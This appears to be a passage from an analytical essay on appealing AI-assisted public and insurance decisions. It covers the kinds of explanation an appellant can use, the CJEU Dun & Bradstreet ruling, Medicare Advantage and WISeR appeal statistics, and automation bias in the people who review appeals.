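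An internal system can still affect people outside the office. A tool that summarises disability claims for officials may determine what they know about a claimant. The claimant could find the tool in a register without learning whether anyone had used it on her file. Gaikwad and colleagues draw a related distinction between an agency's duty and a right that a person can invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI use, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but says that it creates no enforceable right. A register is more useful to a journalist or a claimants' organisation than to an individual claimant, because they can use it to decide which records to request.

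The most direct remedy would be to require the office to reopen similar cases after a successful appeal. In the example of the faulty summaries, if the office had recorded which documents each summary used, it could search the 5,000 refusals for files with an unused medical letter. Suppose it found 400, including many in which the letter made no difference. If each took an hour to check, one official could finish in about eleven weeks, and the ninety people who had not appealed would then get a new decision. Without that record, the office would have to reread all 5,000 files.

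Governments resist duties to correct old errors because doing so can be expensive. Under section 27 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998, when a higher tribunal or court finds that the benefits department has misread the law, other claimants can generally benefit only from the date of the ruling. This protects the budget but gives the department less reason to settle a doubtful point early.

Australia's reforms after Robodebt do not include a duty to reopen cases. The new Administrative Review Tribunal, which opened in October 2024, must report systemic problems to ministers and publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It can compel a department to attend a hearing, and can send important cases to a senior panel whose decisions most other members must consider in similar cases. Kyrou believes that, with these powers, the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March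 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a panel decision by settling the case, although the tribunal could still have alerted ministers.

An early test was not encouraging. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated another kind of welfare debt. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced in October that it would review affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. A department may have good reasons to think a tribunal is wrong, but the usual way to establish this is to appeal.

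### The evidence that appeals supply

Defenders of individual appeals can reply that collective challenges often depend on them. In Robodebt, the appeals produced hundreds of decisions questioning the calculation, and Carney's decisions set out the legal argument. He later published that argument in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018), where he also blamed the tribunal's closed hearings and unpublished decisions for its lack of influence. The government conceded in 2019 in a case that one woman brought about her own debt. Appellants can also supply facts that an auditor looking for patterns in the files would not find there, such as the weeks in which they did not work.

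This is a good reason to keep individual appeals, but it does not show that they are enough. The government conceded more than two and a half years after Carney's decision. Throughout that time, the department knew of the objection but the public knew little about it. According to AUSPUBLAW, the tribunal generally helped people who had the stamina to get through up to two internal reviews and a hearing. But their success did nothing for people who paid a debt they did not owe because they assumed the department was right.

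AI models that learn from data may make it more important to connect appeals with collective remedies. Averaging used the same calculation in every case, so one well-reasoned decision could show what was wrong with it. A language model might omit a letter from one summary and include a similar letter in the next, and a single successful appeal would not show whether such omissions were rare or common. To find out, the office would need to record the reason for each successful appeal and compare the results across many cases. In 2024, the Ombudsman examined four Australian agencies and found that they could do more to learn from tribunal outcomes, particularly from cases they had settled before the tribunal made a decision.

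## What an appellant needs to know

The four positions differ first on whether an explanation of an AI recommendation gives the affected person grounds for appeal. Supporters of a general right to appeal ask for explanations because they expect appellants to use them. People who would allow appeals only against the final decision reply that an appellant needs the official's reasons but not an explanation of the AI recommendation. Much depends on the kind of explanation, because some can reveal an error and others mostly help a person do better next time.

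### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a research funder uses a model to score applications for early-career grants. The model gives 8 points for each publication in the past five years and 30 for a commitment from the host university, and subtracts 4 for each year since the doctorate. The pass mark is 50.

One applicant has six publications, but the funder's database missed two that appeared under her former surname. She has a commitment from her university and finished her doctorate seven years ago. The model therefore gives her 32 + 30 − 28 = 34 points. A programme officer sees the score and rejects the application. The funder could explain the score in three ways.

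| Explanation | Wording of the letter | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Main factors | "Your publications and the years since your doctorate weighed most." | Where an error might be, but not whether there is one |
| Counterfactual | "With two more publications you would have passed." | How to do better next time |
| Rule and data | The points for each item, the pass mark, and her record: four publications, seven years, one commitment | That two publications are missing, and that counting them would bring her to 50 |

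A counterfactual explanation can be true and still mislead an applicant. Suppose she has six publications, but the funder's record lists only four, and the rejection letter says she would have passed with two more. She concludes that she needs eight and may spend a year writing two more. If the letter had said "with six publications you would have passed", she would have seen the mistake at once. A counterfactual can reveal a wrong record if it states the value that would have been enough, but a funder that writes its letters as advice is likely to leave that value out.

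With the rule and data, she can also dispute the rule. If she spent two of the seven years on parental leave, and the funder's published guidelines promise to discount leave, she can argue for another 8 points. The list of main factors would help her most if it included something the funder should have ignored, such as her nationality.

### What common explanation methods can prove

A model that learns from data rarely has a rule this short. An office would usually explain such a model with software that examines how changes in the input affect the output. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, published in May 2026, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König ask whether three such methods can show that a decision was wrong. They define contestability as the counterpart of recourse. Contestability concerns the evidence that could overturn a decision.

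Freiesleben, Meding and König distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest ground for appeal to the weakest. Their main example is a lender. The outcome *y* is 1 if an applicant would repay a loan and 0 if she would not. The lender cannot observe *y* in advance, so it uses facts about her, *x*, and wants to approve the loan if the true probability of repayment, *p*(*x*), is above a threshold. In practice it has only the model's estimate of that probability and the facts in its records, and either can be wrong.

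- **Normative contestability:** the decision does not match *y*, as when the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.
- **Epistemic contestability:** the decision does not match what the true facts and the true probability would justify.
- **Somewhere contestability:** the lender would make an error of the epistemic kind about the applicant or about someone similar to her.
- **Somewhere inaccuracy:** the model's estimate is off for the applicant or for someone similar.

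Only the first two are reasons to reverse the decision. Both concern whether the decision serves the lender's own aims, not whether those aims or the threshold are fair.

Freiesleben and colleagues then pair each explanation method with a common intuition about lending and assume the intuition is correct, which favours the methods. For counterfactuals, the intuition is that very similar applications should get the same answer. In a set of 1,000 German credit records, they found a rejected applicant whom their model would have approved if the applicant had requested 1,382 instead of 1,344. If such a small difference shouldn't matter, the model must be wrong about one of the two amounts, but its mistake might be approving the larger one.

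A simplified version of one of their counterexamples shows how this can happen. A lender uses a model to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, with a threshold of 0.5 for approval. One applicant's true chance is 0.20, but the model estimates 0.40, so the lender refuses. Another applicant's true chance is 0.26, but the model estimates 0.52, so the lender approves. The first applicant can rightly complain of inconsistency, but the lender should have refused both because their true chances are below the threshold.

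The second method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case and gives each fact a weight. For the applicant in the credit records, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, so asking for more money improved the chance of approval. This conflicts with the intuition that a larger loan is riskier, but it proves only that the model's estimate is wrong for some similar case, perhaps by too little to change any decision.

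The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer. In the credit data, a simpler model refused all 83 training applicants who had certain types of current account and wanted loans for longer than 31.5 months. If good savings should have been enough for approval, the model is wrong about some people who meet both sets of conditions, but an appellant would still have to show that she is one of them.

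These results are proofs and counterexamples, and Freiesleben and colleagues did not test whether appellants could use the explanations. The credit records are only an illustration. The model behind the 38-unit jump was a decision tree that the researchers let overfit, so it learned accidental details of its training data. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%. A lender's model might behave this oddly much less often, but the logical point would still apply.

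An odd explanation may still be enough to start an appeal. Huang and Grote require only a serious possibility of error before an office reviews a case, and a refusal that depends on 38 units arguably meets that standard. But the office could not treat every nearby error as grounds for review. As Freiesleben and colleagues point out, most models are wrong somewhere, so the office would have to review nearly everyone's case.

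### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong fact in the record, such as the grant applicant's missing publications. If she proves the correct number and the model would have passed her with it, the funder can defend the result only by doubting its own model. They recommend that people be able to see the data about them and have "what-if" access, where they try a limited number of other inputs and see the result.

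An appellant can also submit evidence that the model didn't use. For example, a student whose work was flagged by cheating-detection software can produce drafts and a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions are as good as the evidence allows, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, nobody has a model that includes the student's drafts, so she has to persuade a person that they matter. To decide what to submit, she needs a list of what the system used more than an explanation of how it worked.

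The third kind is disagreement among equally good models, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose a lender trains 100 models on the same data and varies only arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point. All perform about equally well, but 60 would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. A lender that picked one at random would therefore have at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong.

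This is weaker evidence than a wrong record. The refusal may be right and the 40 approvals mistaken, so the split does not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues do not say how much disagreement should lead to a reversal. A 60–40 split seems to justify having a person study the case, but not approving the loan without that review. The appellant also cannot produce this evidence herself, since only the lender or an auditor could train the other models.

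### When a counterfactual is evidence of error

Huang and Grote's August 2026 paper is somewhat more favourable to counterfactuals, especially those that change only something the office should have ignored. In one example, a rejected job applicant called Kenji would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the first counterfactual, but the second gives him grounds to contest the rejection. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the second even if it isn't the smallest change.

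Some counterfactuals become evidence only when the person adds facts of their own. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, challenged employers that had used personality tests to screen applicants for low-skilled service jobs. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and was not relevant to the work, and reports from earlier jobs helped him do this. The same counterfactual might be useless to an applicant whose illness had affected their work.

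Huang and Grote also give the hypothetical example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. This reasoning is sensible for most people, because vegan diets often contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the model is wrong about him if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

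They consider counterfactuals a poor tool for finding wrong data, such as a mistaken record of a mortgage applicant's debts. It is easier and more reliable to show the applicant the record and ask whether it is correct.

An office can also choose which counterfactuals to disclose, and it has little reason to choose the embarrassing ones. Disclosing all of them becomes impractical as the number of characteristics grows. To check for discrimination on two characteristics, such as race and sex, a person needs three counterfactuals, because a model might treat a white man differently without treating white people or men differently in general. For five characteristics, they need 31, even if each has only one alternative.

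Huang and Grote suggest letting affected people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. Without a limit, someone might ask enough questions to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. Case workers would be expensive, and the paper leaves open how much cost is acceptable.

All of this assumes that the model makes the decision. If an official decides after seeing the model's output, a counterfactual describes only how the recommendation would have changed. In the grant example, two more publications would have raised the score to the pass mark, but the programme officer might still have rejected the application. Suppose the officer rejected it because "the applicant's track record is not yet competitive". If the officer relied on the database's figure of four publications, correcting it undermines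 the decision as well as the score. If the officer read the applicant's CV, counted six publications and still found them weak, the database error did not affect the decision.

She therefore needs to know which record the officer used and what the officer concluded from it. An explanation of the score cannot replace the officer's reasons, which supports part of the case for appealing only the final decision. But those reasons alone would not be enough, because "not yet competitive" does not reveal the missing publications.

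### What 21 people wanted to know

Researchers have seldom asked affected people what information they would use. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to holidaymakers, 16 of them in the Netherlands or Spain. Their scenario was based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but had not deployed as of January 2024. When someone reported an address, the system would estimate the probability of an illegal rental, and this estimate would serve as a recommendation to the officials who decided whether to investigate.

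Each participant read an invented letter from their own city. It was a first warning for illegal renting, mentioned penalties of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone. They then saw an information sheet about the system, which listed weighted factors. The top two were the street code (+3.87) and whether the report against them was anonymous (+2.5).

All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out, and they could not learn this from the weights. One asked for the concrete reason and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision to check whether they had broken it. Their reaction fits the grant example, since an owner cannot confirm or deny a weight of +3.87 for a street. She could respond to a statement that the city had found her flat advertised on certain dates without a permit.

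Participants' interest in the system itself varied with how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly did not want to learn how it worked, because they could not see how they would use the information. Those with more technical knowledge asked about the data, but generally only those with experience of fairness in AI wanted details of the model and its development. Some participants began to question the system when they imagined that they had never rented out the property, because they would then have to prove that no rental had taken place.

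They also asked for practical help. They generally preferred a human to review appeals, and many thought this person should understand AI. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge, who could ask questions for them and knew about similar cases. They thought it would work better to act as a group when challenging the system rather than their own warning. A few wanted compensation for the time they would lose correcting the city's mistake, and one suggested that officials talk to the person before sending any warning.

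The interviews show what people look for, but they probably make appellants seem better prepared than they are. Every participant had a university degree, and nobody faced a real penalty. A few said they would not have read the information sheet outside the interview, although some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. A benefit claimant with less education and no income might need the third party more and have less use for the sheet.

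### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law now requires a fairly concrete explanation of some automated decisions. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court called CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, she learned that the firm had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The firm claimed the rest was a trade secret.

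An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted the explanation, so CK went to court again. The second court's expert thought that the firm should give her her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the firm should also provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

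According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible.

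In the grant example, the ruling requires something close to the rule and data, and treats the counterfactual as a possible addition. This priority seems right, since the counterfactual alone would not have revealed the missing publications. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to what-if access and to information about disagreement among models. The ruling's remark about different data gives some support to a right to what-if access.

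An organisation that claims a trade secret, or says that the explanation would expose other people's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. According to Antunes (2025), the authority or court can summarise, redact or anonymise what it discloses. A person who receives only a summary still depends on someone else to check the calculation, but this is better than relying on the company's own account.

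The ruling concerns automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so it may not help the grant applicant if the programme officer was meaningfully involved. She can still request a copy of her personal data, a more general right that does not depend on who made the decision, and the copy should show four publications. An explanation may also come too late for an appeal. CK was still trying to get hers more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled for her, and even the usual month for answering a request would use up most of a six-week appeal deadline.

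### Whether disclosure invites gaming

Offices often object that people who know how a model works will manipulate it. Huang and Grote take this seriously but do not estimate how often it happens. They add that people in privileged positions are better able to manipulate a model, which could increase inequality over time. The objection is plausible for the grant model, because a researcher who knows that each publication earns 8 points could split one good paper into three weak ones.

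The risk of gaming depends on what the funder discloses. Showing the applicant her own record gives her very little to manipulate, and it reveals the error. Knowing that the model penalised her nationality wouldn't help her game it much either. The advice to publish two more papers is much easier to exploit, and it is the least useful of the three explanations for an appeal. If the funder fears gaming, it could show her the record, let her correct it, and run the model again without publishing the points. She would have to trust the funder to do this properly, so an appeal reviewer should be able to see the full calculation.

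Secrecy also makes the process less fair. Applicants at large universities can often learn from colleagues and grant offices what a funder rewards, so hiding the rule mainly disadvantages people without such contacts. And some people respond to disclosure by improving. For example, a borrower who pays off a debt because the lender said it counted against him becomes a better risk.

The objection to disclosure is strongest for fraud detection. If a benefit office revealed that it investigates deposits above a certain amount, people committing fraud would keep their deposits just below it. The office could keep the threshold secret and still tell a claimant which deposit it is asking about, so that she can explain, for example, that it was a loan from her sister. If she suspects that the threshold is unlawful or that the office applied it wrongly, an authority or court could examine it in confidence,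 much as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires for trade secrets.

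## Whether people appeal and whether appeal reviewers change outcomes

Someone who knows enough to dispute an AI recommendation still has to appeal, and the outcome then depends on the appeal reviewer. The most extensive recent figures on how often people appeal and how often reviewers change the outcome come from American health insurance. Patients there are in a similar position to benefit claimants, because an insurer reads their file, sometimes with the help of AI, and refuses to pay for something.

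### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About 33 million of them get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. For costly care, such as a hospital stay or chemotherapy, these insurers usually require prior authorization, which means the doctor asks in advance and the insurer decides whether the care is medically necessary.

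*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest annual figures. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore changed about nine of every 100 denials on appeal.

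These figures cover only the first stage of appeal, in which an insurer reviews its own denial. Insurers reverse themselves four times out of five. KFF suggests that either the insurer should have approved the request in the first place or the request lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In the second case, the denial may have been correct given what was in the file at the time, and clearer instructions to doctors would help more than a better model.

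These data don't show how much AI contributed. Insurers report totals for each contract with the government, without recording where they used AI or even which services they denied. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, is testing the collection of data by plan and service, which it expects to extend to all plans in 2027. That might show whether insurers deny some kinds of care unusually often, but not necessarily why.

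The trend also provides little evidence about AI's effect. The overturn rate has been above 80% in every year since 2019, a period in which insurers' use of AI presumably grew. High overturn rates also occur where people make the original decisions. In Britain, for example, claimants have for years won around two-thirds of tribunal hearings on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit.

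### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Litigants sometimes treat an overturn rate as a measure of how often a system is wrong. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit against a large Medicare Advantage insurer. The plaintiffs claimed that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, and inferred that the insurer's authorization tool had a high error rate. The best-known complaint of this kind, against UnitedHealth, also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both allegations are true, fewer than two in every thousand denials are overturned on appeal.

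Suppose an office refuses 100 claims. Twelve people appeal, and the reviewer overturns ten of the refusals, an overturn rate of 83%. If the reviewer decided all twelve appeals correctly, ten of those refusals were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 88, so the share of all 100 refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 10%, if those 88 were all right, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

More generally, if people appeal a share *a* of refusals and reviewers overturn a share *v* of the appealed refusals, the error rate lies between *av* and *av* + (1 − *a*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *a*, so it depends only on the share of refusals that people appeal. A higher overturn rate raises both limits equally.

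The same calculation works for Medicare. The rows for traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, use KFF's figures for 2022, the latest year with comparable data on appeals. The limits are calculated from those figures, with a partly overturned denial counted as wrong.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
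| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| Ambulance transport only | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Medical equipment only | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |

The higher overturn rate for denials of medical equipment does not show that they were less reliable than denials of ambulance transport. Few people appealed equipment denials, and those who did may have picked their strongest cases. Either kind of denial could be the less reliable one within the limits.

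Where people know about a refusal and can afford to fight it, those with good cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate is probably near the lower limit. This reasoning failed badly for MiDAS, Michigan's older rule-based system, because some people learned of its fraud findings too late to appeal. The agency later judged 85% of the fully automated findings wrong.

The limits also depend on reviewers deciding appeals correctly. The true rate could be below the lower limit if reviewers grant weak appeals to save time, or above the upper limit if they wrongly uphold refusals.

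An office can get a much better estimate by rereading a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the example, suppose that 12% of people appeal every year, and that an auditor rereads a random 200 of the unappealed refusals and finds 20 wrong. That suggests an error rate of about 10% among the 88% who did not appeal, or 8.8% of all refusals. Adding the 10% of all refusals that reviewers overturned brings the total to about 19%. Allowing for chance in a sample of 200, the true rate is probably between 15% and 23%.

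### Appeals in Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare seldom required prior authorization before January 2026, when CMS launched a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, doctors now need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for more than a dozen services, such as steroid injections for back pain. Technology companies assess the requests with the help of AI, and a clinician must review every denial. WISeR should therefore be more informative about AI recommendations than Medicare Advantage.

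The route for challenging a denial is unusual, though. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a doctor can resubmit a refused request and ask to discuss it with a clinician. This is an appeal in the ordinary sense, but it goes back to the company that refused the request. Medicare allows a formal appeal only when a claim for payment has been denied, which means the doctor has to perform the service first, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out. Cohere Health, the company that handles Texas, tells doctors that if they go ahead after a refusal, the claim "will be denied" and they can then appeal. The doctor also has to warn the patient in advance that Medicare may not pay, so a patient who cannot risk the bill will never make a formal appeal, even if her case is strong.

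As of November 2026, neither CMS nor the companies appear to have published how many people appealed under WISeR or how many won. When Think Global Health asked about the programme's data, the companies for Texas and Oklahoma referred it to CMS. The available figures cover approvals and denials. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued CMS for its records, found that two companies had denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. In Washington state, the contractor had approved 47% of the requests it decided by 30 March, according to Health Care Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, which summarises a report by an advocacy group opposed to the programme. In Texas, 62% of early requests were initially approved, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). Traditional Medicare's earlier prior authorization schemes approved about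 77% of requests in 2024, but they covered other services, so the lower WISeR rates could reflect stricter reviews or more doubtful requests.

The reports of individual challenges are anecdotal. Cantwell's critical report on the programme, *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman with severe back pain. The contractor denied his injection on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, after his doctor challenged the denial. Since Edgerly had not yet had the injection, the challenge was presumably a resubmission, which a count of formal appeals would leave out.

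Some people could not have challenged a decision in time because nobody had told them about it. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the programme's first three months. One concerned Zyter, the Arizona contractor, which had not sent doctors or patients any decision letters. In another, CMS told Virtix Health, the Washington contractor, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and that it was meeting the programme's deadlines by the end of February.

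CMS pays the companies a share of the money that their denials save. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that a company gets nothing for a denial that is later reversed, whether on resubmission or on appeal. This should discourage careless denials, but how strongly depends on how many people object. If rates for formal appeals matched those in traditional Medicare in 2022, companies would lose their payment for only 1.8% of denials. Resubmissions are probably a stronger deterrent, since they are easier to make and the company bears the cost of handling them. CMS also cuts payments to companies with poor scores for accuracy and timeliness, but only by 5–10%, according to EFF.

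Some patients may have given up before receiving a decision they could appeal. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports on a study by the health economist Hannah Neprash and the physician Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Relative to the other states, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeal figures are not enough to determine this, because they leave out patients who accepted a denial and patients whose doctors never requested authorization.

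### Whether an appeal process seems fairer

Supporters of a right to appeal expect it to make decisions more acceptable, including to people who never use it. The experimental evidence for this is mixed.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, studied how people experience contesting a social media platform's content decisions. In an online experiment, they compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured whether participants found the decision fair, accountable and trustworthy and felt in control. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings. In their appeals, participants objected to the particular decision but also to automated moderation in general and to the platform's inconsistency, problems that a reviewer of single cases could not have fixed.

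In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) had people choose repeatedly between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. This method, called conjoint analysis, shows how much each feature matters to people when they must trade one against another. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part, and a quick result. In a separate survey, they also rated human review with participation as the fairest process. One reason was that it seemed most likely to produce a favourable outcome, so the ratings partly reflect a hope of winning.

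Yurrita, Draws and colleagues' *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) is the most direct test of how an appeal affects perceived fairness. They gave 267 people a scenario about an automated loan decision and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the outcome. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when the applicant could contest the decision. Explanations improved their ratings of the information they received, but human oversight had no detectable effect on either rating. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests, based on this result, that merely having human oversight may not be enough to make a system seem fairer.

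That reading is reasonable, although a study of 267 people spread over several combinations of features could easily miss a small effect. It also fits what Lyons and colleagues found. People may care little whether an official reviewed the original decision (they cannot observe this) and still want a human to hear their appeal. If so, an office that wants to seem fair would do better to offer an appeal than to advertise its routine human checks.

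It is harder to explain why contestability helped in the loan scenario but not in the social media experiment. People may think better of an appeal process when they read about it than when they have to write an appeal, or they may have already distrusted the platform. Neither experiment followed people through a real appeal to a result that mattered to them, so there is little evidence about what a benefit claimant would think after waiting three months and losing.

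### How recommendations influence the people who check them

An appeal reviewer who presumes the AI was right will uphold refusals that should have been overturned. Experiments on automation bias suggest that this risk is real but less uniform than the term implies.

The largest study of officials is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments.

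This is good evidence against special deference to machines. It doesn't show that people judged independently, because they could have deferred too much to both human and machine advice. The second experiment also found that participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whatever its source. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert.

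Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found something similar with Dutch police officers who used a mock predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and explanations did not increase their trust. An open-minded appeal reviewer may well reject a bad recommendation, but one who already suspects people with back pain of exaggerating will be reassured when the AI agrees.

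Stronger automation bias appears in medicine, which is relevant to the clinicians who review WISeR denials. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. Having the original images in front of them the whole time did not prevent these errors.

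Having people answer before they see an AI's advice may reduce overreliance on it. In an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. Designs that forced participants to think for themselves, for example by making them answer before the advice appeared, reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. Participants liked these designs least, so an office that adopted one might have to stop its staff from working around it.

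None of these studies involved appeals. There seems to be no published experiment in which some appeal reviewers saw the AI recommendation and others did not. The bias could be weaker in an appeal, because the reviewer hears an argument against the recommendation. It could also be stronger, because reversing the recommendation means telling a colleague that he was wrong to adopt it.

### What an appeal reviewer needs

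The reviewer needs the original file as well as any AI summary of it. The experiments suggest that the reviewer could read the file and the claimant's argument and write down a provisional view before opening the AI recommendation. The reviewer still needs to see the recommendation, because the claimant may be complaining about it and the reviewer has to be able to explain what went wrong.

A reviewer's independence depends on incentives as well as personal detachment. Medicare Advantage insurers overturn most of the denials they review, so an organisation can correct its own decisions. But a WISeR company loses its payment when it reverses a denial on resubmission, and the doctor can take a formal appeal elsewhere only after treating the patient. Officials have a similar but weaker conflict of interest when they review a close colleague's refusals or when their manager has a target for refusals.

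The reviewer also needs the power to reverse the outcome, not just comment on it. CGS is a contractor that pays Medicare claims. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* explains that in Ohio it processes a claim according to the technology company's review. The first level of formal appeal is a request for a redetermination. If the person handling that request felt bound by the technology company's finding, the appeal would not change the outcome.

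Some appeals depend on how the AI system works as well as on what is in the case file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. A reviewer could then learn, for example, that the version in use in March often missed scanned letters. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, so keeping a dossier for each system would cost far less than hiring an expert for each appellant.

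Staff time is the largest expense in handling appeals. If an office produces 10,000 adverse outcomes a year, people appeal 10% of them, and each appeal takes three hours, appeals take 3,000 hours a year. That requires two posts if each official has about 1,500 hours a year for casework after leave, training and meetings. If people appeal half of the outcomes, appeals take 15,000 hours, which requires ten posts.

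If appeals rose to 5,000 a year and an office kept two reviewer posts, it could spend 36 minutes on each appeal. At a minute a page, the reviewer could not finish the claimant's sixty-page file and would be tempted to rely on the summary the claimant was disputing. Alternatively, the office could keep spending three hours on each appeal and let the queue grow by 4,000 a year. DLA Piper recalls that an earlier Medicare programme paid auditors a share of what they recovered, which led to many denials and a large backlog of appeals. A federal court eventually ordered the government to clear the backlog.

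A short first check would take less staff time. If an official spent twenty minutes on each of 5,000 appeals, fixed the obvious errors or closed the hopeless cases, and passed one in five to a full review, the total would be about 4,700 hours, or just over three posts. This would work well for the claimant with the missing letter, because anyone can quickly see that the summary omits it. Someone whose case depends on a careful reading of the whole file might not get past the first check.

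Appeals also create work for the people who file them. Doctors in Washington said that WISeR had shifted work onto their staff and that challenging a denial could take weeks (Fu, 2026, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*). Hospitals in the state added staff to handle authorizations, according to Cantwell. A benefit claimant has no staff, which may be one reason appeal rates are low.

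### AI tools that help people appeal

Language models have made appeals much easier to write. Fight Health Insurance, a free American tool, drafts an appeal from an insurer's denial letter, and anyone can ask a general chatbot to do the same. The disability claimant could give a chatbot the refusal and her copies of the medical letters. Its reply might include the fact that the office's reasons mention only one doctor, which she could easily miss if she were ill or found official letters hard to read.

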